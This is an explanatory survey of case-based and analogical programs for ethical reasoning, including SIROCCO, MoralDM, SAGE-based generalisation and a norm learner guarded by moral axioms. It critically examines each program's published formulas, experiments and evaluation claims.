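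Part of his reason was that the subject is difficult. The 2011 chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* ranks ethical reasoning with the hardest tasks in artificial intelligence. Besides the disagreement among moral theories, it emphasises that the beliefs people bring to ethical decisions vary widely, are not fully understood and are often tied to religion. A program with a fixed way of weighing safety against loyalty would have to leave out much of this. McLaren also thought that final responsibility for an ethical decision belongs to people, who can use a program's suggestions without giving up their own judgment.

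The first of these reasons might weaken as programs improve, since a system that represented human beliefs much better could avoid some of the simplifications McLaren worried about. The concern about responsibility would remain, because an accurate prediction of what a board would say is different from a decision that somebody can answer for. Suggested precedents can still influence an engineer's judgment. An engineer who sees three precedents about safety and none about confidentiality will probably find the case for disclosure stronger, even if the program doesn't state a conclusion.

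These programs suit teaching because students need practice making arguments more than they need verdicts. The best evidence comes from CATO, which taught legal argument. If a student cited a weak precedent or missed the best way to distinguish an opponent's case, CATO produced the argument an opponent could make in reply. Rissland and colleagues report that in a controlled experiment, it taught the basic skills of legal argument as effectively as an accomplished human instructor. McLaren planned to build an ethics tutor on one of his two programs. Ashley and other colleagues at Pittsburgh developed a related web program, PETE, which guided students through their own analyses of engineering cases. CATO's result suggests that ethics tutors could work too, though students who learn to argue well about ethics may not get better at making ethical decisions.

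### The cost of coding cases

Having to code cases by hand limited both programs. For SIROCCO, a person had to turn each opinion into a sequence of events and connect the board's citations to the right facts. Every new opinion required the same work, and so did every problem a user wanted to submit. A practising engineer would be unlikely to learn a special language just to ask for advice. Hand coding also allows the kind of disagreement the program is meant to help with, since two people may differ about whether a client "demanded" confidentiality or merely asked for it.

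Researchers in law tried to automate some of this work fairly early. Brüninghaus and Ashley built SMILE, which learned to find legally important features in written descriptions of cases. They joined it to the program that predicts outcomes, so the combined system could start from text. Rissland and colleagues report that this system could analyse a problem, predict the result and explain the prediction.

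Language models now offer a more flexible way to extract such information, and a recent system applies them to the same engineering board's opinions. One example is Case 24-2, which concerns an engineer's use of artificial intelligence. The system separates professional roles, principles and obligations from the circumstances and resources of the case, and also records events, actions, capabilities and constraints. A professional role gives rise to principles, which specify concrete obligations. SIROCCO mainly coded events and the board's citations, so the newer scheme makes more of the reasoning between them explicit.

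Automation would remove much of the labour but complicate testing. The board's opinions are public, so a language model's training data may include them. The model could then reproduce the provisions cited in an old case without determining why they apply. Testers could avoid this by using the new case studies that NSPE releases each year. They could give only the facts to a model that finished training before the release and check whether it predicts the board's citations, which is close to the task that McLaren set for SIROCCO.

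## How MoralDM transfers a decision from a solved case

Unlike SIROCCO, MoralDM makes its own decisions. Morteza Dehghani, Kenneth Forbus and their colleagues at Northwestern University built it to reproduce the choices people make in psychological experiments on moral dilemmas. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai et al., 2008) describes two ways it reaches a decision. One part of the program applies moral rules that the researchers wrote by hand. The other compares the new dilemma with ones the program has already solved and carries over the decision from those that match.

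### Structure mapping

The comparison follows structure mapping, a theory of analogy that the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983. According to this theory, people draw an analogy by matching the relations in two situations, and they give much less weight to the characteristics of the individual things involved. A description contains entities (people and objects), attributes of single entities, such as being a nurse, and relations between entities, such as one person treating another. Higher-order relations connect whole statements instead of entities. Causation is the most important of these in moral cases because it links an action to its result.

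Suppose a nurse gives the last dose of a drug to one patient, which causes another patient to die. In a second case, a nurse gives a patient a dose of a drug and then drives home. In a third, a lifeguard swims to one child, which causes another child to drown. Structure mapping ranks the first and third cases as the better match because they alone contain the relation in which helping one person causes another to die. It therefore pairs the nurse with the lifeguard, even though the first two cases look more alike, since both have a nurse, a patient and a drug.

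The theory also gives more weight to matched statements that are connected, so five that belong to one causal chain count for more than five unconnected ones. Gentner calls this preference systematicity. It makes sense if analogies are meant for drawing inferences, because a connected system gives some reason to expect that a missing piece of the target resembles the corresponding piece of the source.

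Brian Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner turned the theory into a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), in 1989. SME takes two descriptions in a logical notation and gives each possible correspondence a starting score. A match between two relations then passes some of its score down to the matches between the things they relate. The pairing of nurse and lifeguard therefore gains from the causal match above it, while a pairing of two nurses with no match above it gains very little. SME uses these scores to build a consistent overall mapping, whose total score measures how similar the two cases are.

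Finally, SME draws candidate inferences from statements in the source case that have no counterpart in the target but are connected to statements that do. In MoralDM, the important inference is which option to choose. SME's score does not measure moral relevance, so MoralDM depends on what people put into the descriptions, and on some further checks, to account for it.

### The famine convoy and protected values

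The main example, from a study by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1999), involves a convoy taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting it to a second, larger camp would save 1,000 people but cause 100 people in the first camp to die. Dehghani (2009) reports in *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* that 63% of participants chose not to divert the convoy, even though diverting it would have saved more lives.

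Baron and Mark Spranca had attributed such answers to protected values, which people refuse to trade off against other goods. Philip Tetlock called much the same thing sacred values. People who hold a protected value tend to care more about the nature of their own action than about how much good it does, so they are less sensitive to quantities. Someone who holds life as a protected value may think causing 100 deaths is as wrong as causing 1,000.

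Baron and Spranca rejected the simpler explanation that such people give life infinite worth, because a person who did so would devote all her effort and money to saving lives, and people don't. MoralDM therefore keeps the worth of a life finite and is designed to make the numbers matter less.

The program cannot read the original story. Someone first rewrites it in simplified English, as four short sentences about the convoy, the people at risk and the effects of the order. A language system called EA NLU then translates these into logic, with help from a person who chooses between possible readings of ambiguous words. It draws on about 1.2 million facts, mostly from ResearchCyc, a large collection of formally stated everyday knowledge. In simplified notation, the result includes:

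- choices: order, inaction
- causes(choose order, 1,000 people saved)
- causes(choose order, 100 people die)
- causes(choose inaction, 1,000 people die)

The simplified text never mentions doing nothing as an option. The system infers it because the reader can give the order and the 1,000 people will die if the reader doesn't.

Dehghani and colleagues use the translator partly to limit what they call tailorability, the possibility that researchers encode a dilemma in whatever way makes their program succeed. Truth-Teller and SIROCCO had no such protection, since people wrote all their encodings directly. The translator gives MoralDM only partial protection, because a person still decides how to rephrase the story.

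The program then checks for protected values, which its knowledge base lists for the culture it is modelling. The list includes people dying. According to the rules in Dehghani's thesis, an option involves a protected value if choosing it causes an event on that list. Both options qualify, because the order would cause 100 deaths and inaction would cause 1,000.

### When two utilities count as close

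MoralDM next adds up the good and bad consequences of each option. The order saves 1,000 people and kills 100, so its utility is 1,000 − 100 = 900. The same procedure gives inaction a utility of −900. This exaggerates the gap, since the options differ by 900 deaths but their utilities differ by 1,800.

The program then judges whether the utilities are close or far apart, using a simplified form of a method that Philippe Dague developed for reasoning about rough magnitudes. A number k between 0 and 1 determines how coarse the comparison is:

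- A is close to B if |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|)
- A is smaller than B if |A| ≤ k × |B|
- A is distant from B if |A − B| > k × max(|A|, |B|)

For example, 80 and 100 differ by 20, so they are close if k is at least 0.2. Raising k makes more pairs count as close, so the program becomes less sensitive to quantity.

For utilities a and b, the starting value is

k = 1 − |a/b|

and the adjustment is

ε = k/(1 − k) if k < ½, or ε = (1 − k)/k if k ≥ ½

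If a protected value is at stake, the program replaces k with k + ε, which makes the utilities more likely to count as close. Otherwise, it uses k − ε.

The formulas do not produce the result given in the worked example. For the convoy, k = 1 − |900/−900| = 0. Because k is less than ½, ε = 0/(1 − 0) = 0, and k stays at 0 with or without a protected value. Dehghani and colleagues instead give ε as 1, raise k to 1, and conclude that the utilities are close.

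The companion papers by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues don't resolve the mismatch. *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making* prints the same formulas with the same example. *MoralDM* leaves out the formula for ε and refers readers to the order-of-magnitude paper. The thesis repeats the mismatch a year later.

Changing ε to 1 would not fix the example. With k at 1, the utilities are close only if they differ by at most 900, but they differ by 1,800. A positive and a negative utility always differ by more than the larger of their absolute values, so no permitted value of k can make them close. Ignoring the minus sign would make the two utilities equal, so they would be close even at k = 0 and the protected value would have no effect.

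The program presumably computed something that the published formulas don't capture. This need not affect the test results, which come from the program, but nobody could rebuild this part of it from the papers alone. It is clear, though, that when a protected value is at stake, MoralDM is meant to treat the outcomes as roughly equal unless the gap between them is very large.

The program also adjusts k for the causal structure of the dilemma. Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich asked people about a bomb that threatens nine restaurant guests. People were more willing to throw the bomb onto a patio, where it would kill one guest, than to throw one guest onto the bomb. The numbers are the same in both cases, so people seem to give them more weight when they act on the threat than when they act on a victim. The three 2008 papers reverse this and describe the program as less sensitive to numbers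 when the action targets the threat. The thesis describes the setting in a way that matches the finding. The discrepancy doesn't affect the convoy case, because Dehghani treats its two options as having the same causal structure.

With a protected value at stake and the utilities close, the hand-written rules select inaction. Dehghani and colleagues describe the rule as choosing the option that does not violate a protected value, but that cannot fully explain the convoy decision, because people die either way. The version printed in the thesis explicitly requires the chosen option to be inaction, so the preference for doing nothing comes directly from the programmers. If the utilities had been far apart, a different rule would have chosen the option with the higher total utility despite the protected value.

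### The match with the traffic-funds case

MoralDM can reach the same answer by analogy. The source case, also from Ritov and Baron, concerns a road safety programme that saves 50 lives a year in one area. The same money could save 200 lives in another area, but the 50 people in the first would then die. MoralDM has already solved this case and stored its decision to leave the money where it is.

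| Source case: traffic funds | Target case: food convoy |
|---|---|
| Transferring the funds | Redirecting the convoy |
| Leaving the funds in place | Leaving the convoy on its route |
| 200 people in the second area | 1,000 people in the second camp |
| 50 people in the first area | 100 people in the first camp |
| Decision: leave the funds in place | No decision yet |

Money and food trucks share few attributes, but the causal relations in the two cases are the same. Acting saves a larger group and causes a smaller group to die, while doing nothing has the opposite effect. SME matches these relations, along with the options and groups they connect. The source decision has no counterpart in the convoy case, so SME proposes choosing inaction there too.

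The 2008 version accepts this inference only if the match passes two tests. The similarity score, adjusted for the size of the scenario, must exceed a threshold. The utilities must also have the same relation to each other in both cases, because a dilemma decided by the numbers would be a poor guide to one that wasn't. The program classifies the utilities as close in both cases, so it accepts the inference.

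The second test makes the analogy partly dependent on the rules, because the list of protected values influences whether the utilities count as close. That result determines which source cases are eligible, so an error in the list could affect both parts of the program. Dehghani set the threshold at 0.45 after trying values between 0.35 and 0.6 on four scenarios from his test set. The later tests were therefore not completely separate from the tuning, which makes them weaker evidence for the threshold.

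In the *MoralDM* paper, the analogy runs in the other direction, with the convoy as the source and the traffic funds as the target. Both directions work because the program treats any solved case as a possible precedent. A casuist would start from a paradigm case with a clear verdict, but MoralDM doesn't distinguish such a verdict from a decision that 37% of people would reject.

### Votes among cases, and rules that override them

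MoralDM compares the target with every solved case in its library, including the traffic case. Each match that passes the tests counts as one vote for an option, and the program chooses the option with the most votes. If there is a tie, it chooses the option whose supporting cases have the higher average similarity.

Similarity therefore mainly determines which cases get a vote. If three cases that score 0.5 favour inaction and two that score 0.9 favour acting, the program recommends inaction. Three nearly identical dilemmas about public funds would also count as three votes. A lawyer using HYPO would expect the precedent most on point to carry special weight, but MoralDM counts it the same as any other admitted case.

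Blass and Forbus later objected to the exhaustive comparison on different grounds. They argued that it would take too much computation with as many cases as a person knows, and that it is an implausible account of how people think. They changed how the program retrieves cases and let it use generalisations built from several cases.

The vote produces only the analogical part's recommendation. If the hand-written rules give the same answer, MoralDM reports it. If only one part has an answer, MoralDM uses that one, and if neither does, it makes no decision. When the two disagree, the 2008 version always follows the rules. An analogy can therefore change the final answer only when the rules give none, so adding precedents cannot correct a wrong answer from the rules.

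Dehghani relaxed this in the thesis, letting the decision from the closest source case override the rules if that case is very similar to the target. This seems more like how people use precedents, since a similar enough case can reveal an exception that nobody wrote down. It also makes the program depend more on whether structural similarity is a good guide to moral similarity.

### Three tests against people's choices

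Dehghani and colleagues counted a decision as correct if it matched the choice that participants made in the original psychological study. As the companion *MoralDM* paper specifies, this meant the majority's choice; whether agreement with a majority shows that a moral answer is right is a separate question. The first two experiments had these results:

| Scenarios | Whole program correct | Rules alone | Analogy alone |
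|---|---|---|---|
| 8, from two studies | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 12, from Ritov and Baron | 11 | 8 | 11 |

In the first experiment, the translator processed all eight scenarios, and the program stored each correct decision in its library. Analogy failed on the first scenario because the library was still empty. It failed on two others because their causal structure differed too much from that of the stored cases. In one of these, a torpedo is about to kill six soldiers, and destroying it would kill three others. The action targets the threat itself, and nothing in the convoy case corresponds to that.

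Analogy did not contribute to the perfect score, because the rules answered all eight scenarios correctly and would have overridden analogy in any disagreement. The test was also easier than it looks, because Dehghani and colleagues chose scenarios in which, by their account, participants preferred the option with the lower total utility. A program that always picked that option would also have scored 8 out of 8. Including scenarios in which most people prefer the option with the higher total utility would have shown whether MoralDM can distinguish the two kinds.

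In the second experiment, the rules produced no answer for four of the twelve scenarios. One of these concerned Israeli settlements, and the program had no rule for inferring that Israelis may treat their land as a protected value. Analogy supplied the majority's answer in three of the four, drawing on scenarios such as one about a nature preserve. It failed on the remaining scenario, whose causal structure was unlike that of any other case. This experiment is the best evidence for analogy in the 2008 work, because analogy filled gaps in the rules without anyone having to write new ones.

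However, EA NLU could not translate eight of the twelve scenarios, so the researchers coded those by hand. The translator therefore gave no protection against tailoring for most of the experiment. The library was also unusually helpful because, as the *MoralDM* paper explains, the program compared each scenario with the other eleven, all already solved. The rules could solve only eight of the twelve, so some of the stored decisions must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the participants' own answers.

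Besides the twelve scenarios, that companion paper reports a smaller first experiment on the four scenarios from Waldmann and Dieterich, including the restaurant bomb. MoralDM matched the majority on all four, while analogy alone matched it on three. The scenario that analogy missed again had an unusual causal structure.

The third experiment tested whether analogy improves as the library grows. Dehghani and colleagues took the eight solved scenarios from the first experiment and made a library from every possible combination of one to seven of them, 2⁸ − 2 = 254 libraries in all. For each library, they then used the analogical part, without the rules, to decide each scenario that was missing from it.

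As the case library grew, the program gave more correct answers (r = 0.97) and left fewer problems unanswered (r = −0.95). Wrong answers went from 18% to 25% of all decisions, a change that was not statistically significant. Most of the additional answers were right, but there is no sign that new cases corrected old mistakes.

The figures for the largest libraries rest on only eight decisions, because only eight libraries contain seven cases and each leaves one scenario to test. The 25% error rate at that size therefore means two errors, which may well have come from the two scenarios with unusual causal structures on which analogy failed in the first experiment. The correlations look impressive partly because they summarise seven averages, all calculated from the same eight scenarios.

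Dehghani found a different limit when he put four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas to 270 people in Iran. Two thirds of them regarded human life as a protected value. Of those, 79% chose to send the convoy to the second camp, the reverse of the original result. Many said it was justified to sacrifice a smaller group to save a larger one. So a protected value doesn't always lead people to prefer inaction, contrary to the assumption in MoralDM's rules.

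Dehghani added a rule that selects a sacrifice for the greater good if the culture considers this moral, and the program matched the Iranian majority in all four dilemmas. He wrote the rule after seeing the participants' answers, so the match shows that MoralDM can represent this way of thinking but not that it can predict it. In the convoy dilemma, the rule gives the same answer as counting lives. Dehghani argued that the reasons differ because the participants still considered both groups' lives protected.

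### Cultural stories as source cases

The Iranian answers suggested that people might learn about sacrifice from the stories they grow up with. In *The Role of Cultural Narratives in Moral Decision Making*, Dehghani, Sachdeva and colleagues (2009) tested whether people use such stories as source cases for new dilemmas. They first asked 199 Iranians to list well-known moral and cultural stories. They then chose stories about sacrifice from the most frequently mentioned ones that were neither religious nor political.

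One story is about Pourya Vali, the greatest wrestler of his time. On the morning of a match, he overhears his young opponent's mother praying that her son will win and buy a house with the prize money. Pourya Vali loses on purpose. The researchers did not show participants this story. They wrote new dilemmas that resembled it in different ways and relied on Iranian participants to remember the original.

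The first version changes surface features, so the wrestler becomes a table tennis champion and the opponent needs the money to get married. The second changes the structure by keeping the wrestling but having the mother want the prize for expensive new clothes. The third makes both changes. The fourth changes the protected value by reversing the roles, so the young wrestler overhears the famous champion's mother. If people reason by structure mapping, Iranians should choose the sacrifice more often when only the surface features have changed.

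The participants were 364 Iranians and, as a control group who would not know the stories, 48 American undergraduates. Each read one version, said what the main character should do, named any story it reminded them of, and listed similarities and differences. A second set of dilemmas used the story of Hossein Fahmideh, a boy who destroys an enemy tank at the cost of his own life. The thesis adds a third, about a farmer who risks his life to stop a train before it reaches a blocked track. These are the percentages who chose the sacrifice:

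| Story and participants | Surface changed | Structure changed | Both changed | Protected value changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestler, Iranians | 83% | 65% | 82% | 68% |
| Wrestler, Americans | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Boy soldier, Iranians | 50% | 32% | 45% | 30% |
| Boy soldier, Americans | 33% | 17% | 25% | 22% |
| Farmer, Iranians | 83% | 56% | 47% | Not used |
| Farmer, Americans | 46% | 37% | 48% | Not used |

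In all three sets, Iranians chose sacrifice significantly more often when only the surface had changed than when only the structure had changed. None of the differences among the Americans was significant. The pattern fits structure mapping, except that changing both features should also have reduced the number of sacrifices but hardly did so for the wrestler and the boy soldier.

Dehghani and colleagues suggested that the doubly altered wrestling dilemma reminded people of other stories that also praise sacrifice. The responses offer some support for this. Among people who chose the sacrifice, 31% named a different story in that version, compared with 12% when only the surface had changed. For the third set, Dehghani chose the farmer's story, which has fewer competing stories because Iranian children all read the same version at school, and the exception disappeared in that set.

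Recalling the farmer's story was also not enough to make people apply its verdict. When the dilemma kept the train and the farmer but changed the structure, 98% of Iranians recalled the original. When the surface details changed instead, only 88% recalled it, but far more of them chose the sacrifice. Whether people applied the verdict seems to have depended on how well the two structures matched.

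Some of the structural changes gave people independent reasons to answer differently. Losing a match so that a young man can buy a house is more admirable than losing it so that his mother can buy clothes, even to someone who has never heard of Pourya Vali. In the altered train dilemma, the sacrifice is less necessary because the station manager can reroute the train, and less noble because the man on the track may gain fame and money.

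The American group was too small to be a good test of whether these reasons alone explain the results. Only about a dozen Americans read each of the four versions. Almost none of them chose to lose the wrestling match in any version, so that figure could hardly fall. Their figure for the boy soldier fell from 33% to 17%, the same direction as the Iranians', but that is a difference of about two people. Dehghani did find a significant difference between the two groups' patterns in all three sets.

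The participants' own comparisons also support this conclusion. Among Iranians who reported structural similarities to the wrestler's story, 92% chose the sacrifice, while 71% of those who reported structural differences chose to win. However, participants listed these similarities and differences after answering, so some may have looked for ones that supported the option they had already chosen.

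Dehghani then added the three original stories to MoralDM's library, gave the program the new versions, and added another check on the analogy. Each source case recorded what the main character intended and whether that intention was morally good, and the program accepted an inference only if the corresponding intention in the target had the same moral value. When only surface details had changed, MoralDM transferred the choice to make the sacrifice. When a man would risk his life for fame and money, the intention no longer matched, so the program rejected the analogy and used its rules instead, which chose whatever benefited the main character.

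In this simulation MoralDM reproduces the direction of the Iranian results. But it overstates the effect of a structural change, because it switches completely from sacrifice to self-interest. In the version where the mother wants new clothes, 65% of Iranians still thought the wrestler should lose. The earlier experiments counted the majority's choice as correct, and by that standard the program gets this dilemma wrong.

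## How analogical generalisation builds patterns from several cases

The original MoralDM ran the matching program SME on every solved case in its library, which Blass and Forbus considered unworkable for as many cases as a person remembers. A program could instead retrieve only a few promising cases, as people seem to do. In the psychological research that Blass and Forbus draw on, surface likeness largely determines which stories people recall, and structural likeness then determines which of those they reason from. Surface likeness can mislead, though, because two dilemmas can look almost identical and have opposite verdicts.

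### Two bomb scenarios with opposite verdicts

In Waldmann and Dieterich's restaurant bomb scenarios, participants generally accepted throwing the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest, but not throwing a guest onto the bomb to save the same nine people. Because the scenarios are otherwise so similar, anyone who knows one will probably recall it on meeting the other, and may wrongly copy its answer.

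Protected values don't explain the difference, because both actions kill someone. Blass and Forbus use the principle of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. It permits harm that is a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but forbids harm that is the means of preventing it. Throwing the bomb onto the patio would save the nine guests even if the patio were empty, so the death there is a side effect. The other action can't work without a guest to throw onto the bomb, so harming that guest is the means of the rescue.

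Other explanations fit, such as whether someone acts on the threat or on the victim. Joshua Greene and colleagues found in 2009 that people also object more when someone uses physical force against the victim. Throwing a guest onto a bomb treats the guest's death as a means, acts on the victim and uses force, so comparing the two scenarios cannot isolate the feature that matters. Blass and Forbus acknowledged the criticism of double effect but kept the principle because it gave the simplest account of the answers they wanted to reproduce.

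### Retrieval in two stages

Blass and Forbus found candidates quickly by using MAC/FAC, a model of memory that Forbus, Gentner and Keith Law published in 1994. The name stands for "many are called but few are chosen". Each case has a content vector, a list of numbers that reflects how often each kind of relation or attribute occurs in it. The program uses these vectors to score each stored case against the target, much as in the first stage of SIROCCO. It then passes on the three highest-scoring cases, leaving out any that score well below the best.

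SME then maps each of these cases onto the target and ranks the mappings by structural similarity. It divides each score by the score for mapping the target onto itself, so that scores for long and short dilemmas are comparable. With 1,000 stored cases, SME examines at most three.

The content vectors don't record who does what to whom, so the two bomb scenarios have very similar vectors. If the library contains several such misleading cases, they can take all three places, and SME never examines a better match ranked lower.

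### How SAGE merges cases

The Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine (SAGE) combines similar cases into a generalisation. It takes cases one at a time and uses MAC/FAC to find the most similar item in the library, which may be a single case or an earlier generalisation. If the similarity score is above a fixed threshold, SAGE merges the new case with that item. Otherwise it stores the new case separately, and a later case may still merge with it.

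A generalisation keeps every fact from the cases that went into it. Where those cases have different people or objects in the same role, SAGE replaces them with an abstract placeholder. It also gives each fact a probability, the share of cases in which it is true. When SME compares the generalisation with a new dilemma, it ignores facts whose probability is below a cutoff.

Three short cases show the effect. Someone throws a bomb onto a patio, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, and someone pushes a burning boat away from a crowded pier towards a nearly empty one. Each action saves a group of people and kills one bystander as a side effect. If SAGE merges the cases in that order, the probabilities develop as follows:

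| Fact | Bomb only | Bomb and trolley | Bomb, trolley and boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone redirects a threat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Redirecting it saves a group | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One bystander dies as a side effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The threat is a bomb | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| The threat runs on rails | – | 1/2 | 1/3 |

With a cutoff of 0.4 (an invented figure), the bomb still counts after two cases but not after three. After the third case, containing a bomb no longer helps a new dilemma match. The dilemma matches well only if somebody redirects a threat with the same effects.

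SAGE measures how common a fact is, which is only a rough guide to whether it is relevant. If all three cases had involved bombs, the bomb would have kept a probability of 1. If the bystander on the pier had agreed to take the risk, that consent would have had a probability of 1/3 and dropped out, although many people would consider it the most important fact in the case. The method works best when the stored cases share what matters morally but differ in incidental details, which depends on whoever assembles the library.

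The order of the cases can also affect which generalisations SAGE forms. The matcher can too, because SAGE relies on SME to align the cases. *SMTB* (2026), which presents a faster alternative to SME, reports that SME's search ruled out some mappings that its developers wanted for their own systems.

### A test on eight confusable scenarios

Blass and Forbus tested retrieval and generalisation together on eight of Waldmann and Dieterich's scenarios, which form four pairs like the bomb pair. Double effect permits the action in one scenario of each pair and forbids it in the other. Each scenario therefore had three good potential precedents and four misleading ones, including the very similar scenario it was paired with. Blass and Forbus left out the other dilemmas they had available because the majority's answer to all of them was to do nothing, so a program could have scored well by chance.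 An early test of MoralDM had a similar weakness.

For each scenario, they built a library from every possible subset of the other seven. There are 127 such subsets, leaving out the empty one, and so 1,016 combinations of scenario and library. They compared four methods on them:

- MAC/FAC searching only SAGE's generalisations
- MAC/FAC searching only the individual cases
- MAC/FAC searching generalisations and cases together
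- SME comparing the target with every case, as a baseline

Searching only the generalisations gave exactly the same results as exhaustive matching. With one to four cases in the library, the choice of method made no significant difference. With five to seven, searching only the generalisations and exhaustive matching did significantly better than the other two methods. When the library held all seven other scenarios, the search of individual cases answered six of the eight scenarios correctly, and every other method answered all eight correctly.

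All four methods improved as libraries grew, but much of this improvement follows from how the test was built. As Blass and Forbus explain in their supplement, no method could find the answer without at least one good precedent in the library. Simple counting shows how often there was one:

| Cases in the library | Libraries with at least one good precedent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 89% |
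| 4 | 97% |
| 5 to 7 | 100% |

Even a perfect method would have followed this curve. However, the search of individual cases came close to 100% accuracy with four cases and then fell to 75% with seven, although the larger libraries always contained a good precedent. If none of the retrieved cases worked, the program could search once more without them. These two searches usually covered a whole library of four cases, but a library of seven had enough misleading cases to keep a good one from being retrieved. Blass and Forbus expected accuracy to rise again in much larger libraries but did not test this.

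The researchers believe that generalisations did better because merging cases had removed irrelevant details, such as whether the threat was a bomb or a trolley. Another possible reason is that merging leaves fewer items to search. If SAGE reduced seven cases to two or three items, MAC/FAC could retrieve all of them, so it could not miss a relevant one. The program also needed fewer attempts to find an acceptable answer with generalisations, but either explanation would account for that. Testing it on a library with dozens of generalisations would distinguish between the two.

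Blass and Forbus called their results preliminary, and the large number of trials makes the evidence look stronger than it is. All 1,016 combinations reuse the same eight scenarios, so they are far from independent. With the largest libraries, the difference between 75% and 100% is two scenarios.

### Added reasons and a check against wrong answers

Each solved case in this experiment contained more than a story and a verdict. Blass and Forbus also added a fact that justified the verdict, as a parent would when telling a child a moral story. In plain English, the justification for throwing the bomb onto the patio is roughly this:

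- Both throwing the bomb and doing nothing violate a protected value.
- Neither option affects significantly more people than the other.
- The person is directly responsible for throwing the bomb but not for doing nothing.
- Throwing the bomb prevents a bad outcome.
- The harm it causes is not the means of preventing that outcome.
- Therefore, throwing the bomb is the right choice.

The justification in the thrown-guest scenario has the same structure, except that the harm is the means. Before comparing a new dilemma with the library, the program also used hand-written rules to work out the corresponding facts about the dilemma, including whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

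One of Blass and Forbus's main claims is that their system followed the principle of double effect without anyone stating it explicitly. Nobody gave the program a general rule, but the researchers chose the distinction between means and side effects, calculated how it applied to every dilemma, and listed it among a handful of reasons in every solved case. This weakens the claim, because using a distinction that somebody has already marked is much easier than discovering from stories that it matters. They hoped that a later system would learn the facts about means and side effects by analogy too.

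The program also checks each mapping for consistency. Suppose the new dilemma is the one with the thrown guest, and MAC/FAC retrieves the patio. The mapping implies that the harm in the new dilemma is not a means of preventing the explosion's other deaths. This contradicts a fact the program already has, so it rejects the mapping and tries the next one. If none of the retrieved items passes, it makes its one additional search.

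Because of this check, the program could give the correct answer or no answer, but never a wrong one, as Blass and Forbus state. They measured the proportion of dilemmas that each method solved, so a score of 75% means that the program left a quarter of them unanswered. In the original MoralDM, by contrast, some of the failures of analogy were wrong decisions.

According to Blass and Forbus, exhaustive matching with the new check solved significantly more dilemmas than the old version with libraries of one to six cases. The difference was not significant with seven. They describe their eight scenarios as the same ones Dehghani and colleagues used, but Dehghani and colleagues took theirs from two psychological studies and Blass and Forbus took all of theirs from one, so the comparison may not be exact.

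Giving no answer is often better than giving a wrong one, at least if a person can take over. But the guarantee holds only because the rules supplied a fact that contradicted every misleading case. If the verdict in a new dilemma depended on consent, and nobody had encoded consent, a bad mapping would contradict nothing and the check would let the wrong answer through.

### Learning norms from what people say

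Blass and Forbus's program learned from solved dilemmas, but people also learn many norms by being told them. In *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2021), Taylor Olson and Forbus, who worked together at Northwestern, describe a program that reads simple sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus". It turns each sentence into a frame, a structure with separate places for the behaviour, the context, how common the behaviour is, and whether it is obligatory, optional or impermissible. The program records frequency separately because a behaviour can be both common and wrong, as cheating is.

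Several people may disagree about a norm, and the program combines their statements using Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of weighing evidence that can leave some of the weight uncommitted. For each statement, the program assigns a weight of 0.9 to the evaluation expressed and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. It then calculates each evaluation's belief, which is the weight that supports it, and its plausibility, which is the weight that doesn't contradict it. The program accepts an evaluation if the average of the two is at least 0.9.

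After one person says not to eat on the bus, "impermissible" has a belief of 0.9 and a plausibility of 1. The average is 0.95, so a single sentence is enough. If a second person then says that eating there is fine, the program multiplies the weights and discards the contradictory combination:

- impermissible: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- optional: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- uncommitted: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Dividing each by the total of 0.19 gives about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05. The average of belief and plausibility is now 0.5 for both "impermissible" and "optional", and the program accepts neither.

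Olson and Forbus tested the program on 235 sentences, of which 100 expressed a norm or described how common a behaviour was. It recognised all 100 and wrongly found a norm in four of the others. It then correctly answered 47 questions about what people should do and 47 about what they usually do. These tests measured how well the program interpreted and combined the sentences. As Olson and Forbus acknowledged, it had no way to criticise what it learned, so it would learn a racial stereotype as readily as a rule about buses.

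The program also generalises less than SAGE does. It combines statements about the same behaviour in the same context, but it can't extend a norm against smoking in homes to smoking in coffee shops.

It also treats every speaker as equally reliable, an assumption that a later theory of the same process drops. In *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* (2024), a listener judges a speaker's reliability by asking how often she would be honest in the speaker's situation. For example, if a barista whose boss has just scolded him tells a customer to put on shoes, his words are weak evidence of what he really thinks. The theory also requires that hearing the same testimony again should not increase confidence. The standard formula violates this requirement, since counting one sentence twice would raise its support from 0.9 to 0.99.

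### Training on inverted norms

A system that learns only from examples depends on what the examples contain, as Olson argued in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (2022). Olson and Forbus (2023) tried to limit this dependence in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*. They gave the program moral axioms that no amount of testimony could override. Four prohibited harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and blocking their access to resources, and a fifth required helping others.

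When the program evaluates kicking a dog, it uses general knowledge to infer that a dog is an agent and that kicking harms it. The axiom against harm then makes kicking the dog impermissible, regardless of people's testimony. If no axiom applies, the program uses the judgment that the testimony supports.

Olson and Forbus took their test material from psychological studies of how people distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They reversed every norm in the training data, so that hitting people and eating with one's fingers both became obligatory. A good learner should resist the reversed moral norms but accept the reversed conventions, since conventions really do vary between societies. The program answered as follows:

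| Test items | Correct with axioms | Correct without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral norms based on a prohibition | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Moral norms based on the duty to help | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

With axioms, the program rejected 28 of the 34 reversed moral norms but still learned nearly all the reversed conventions. The one convention it rejected concerned talking back to a teacher, which it classified as harm. When trained on ordinary data, the program answered all 109 items correctly with or without axioms.

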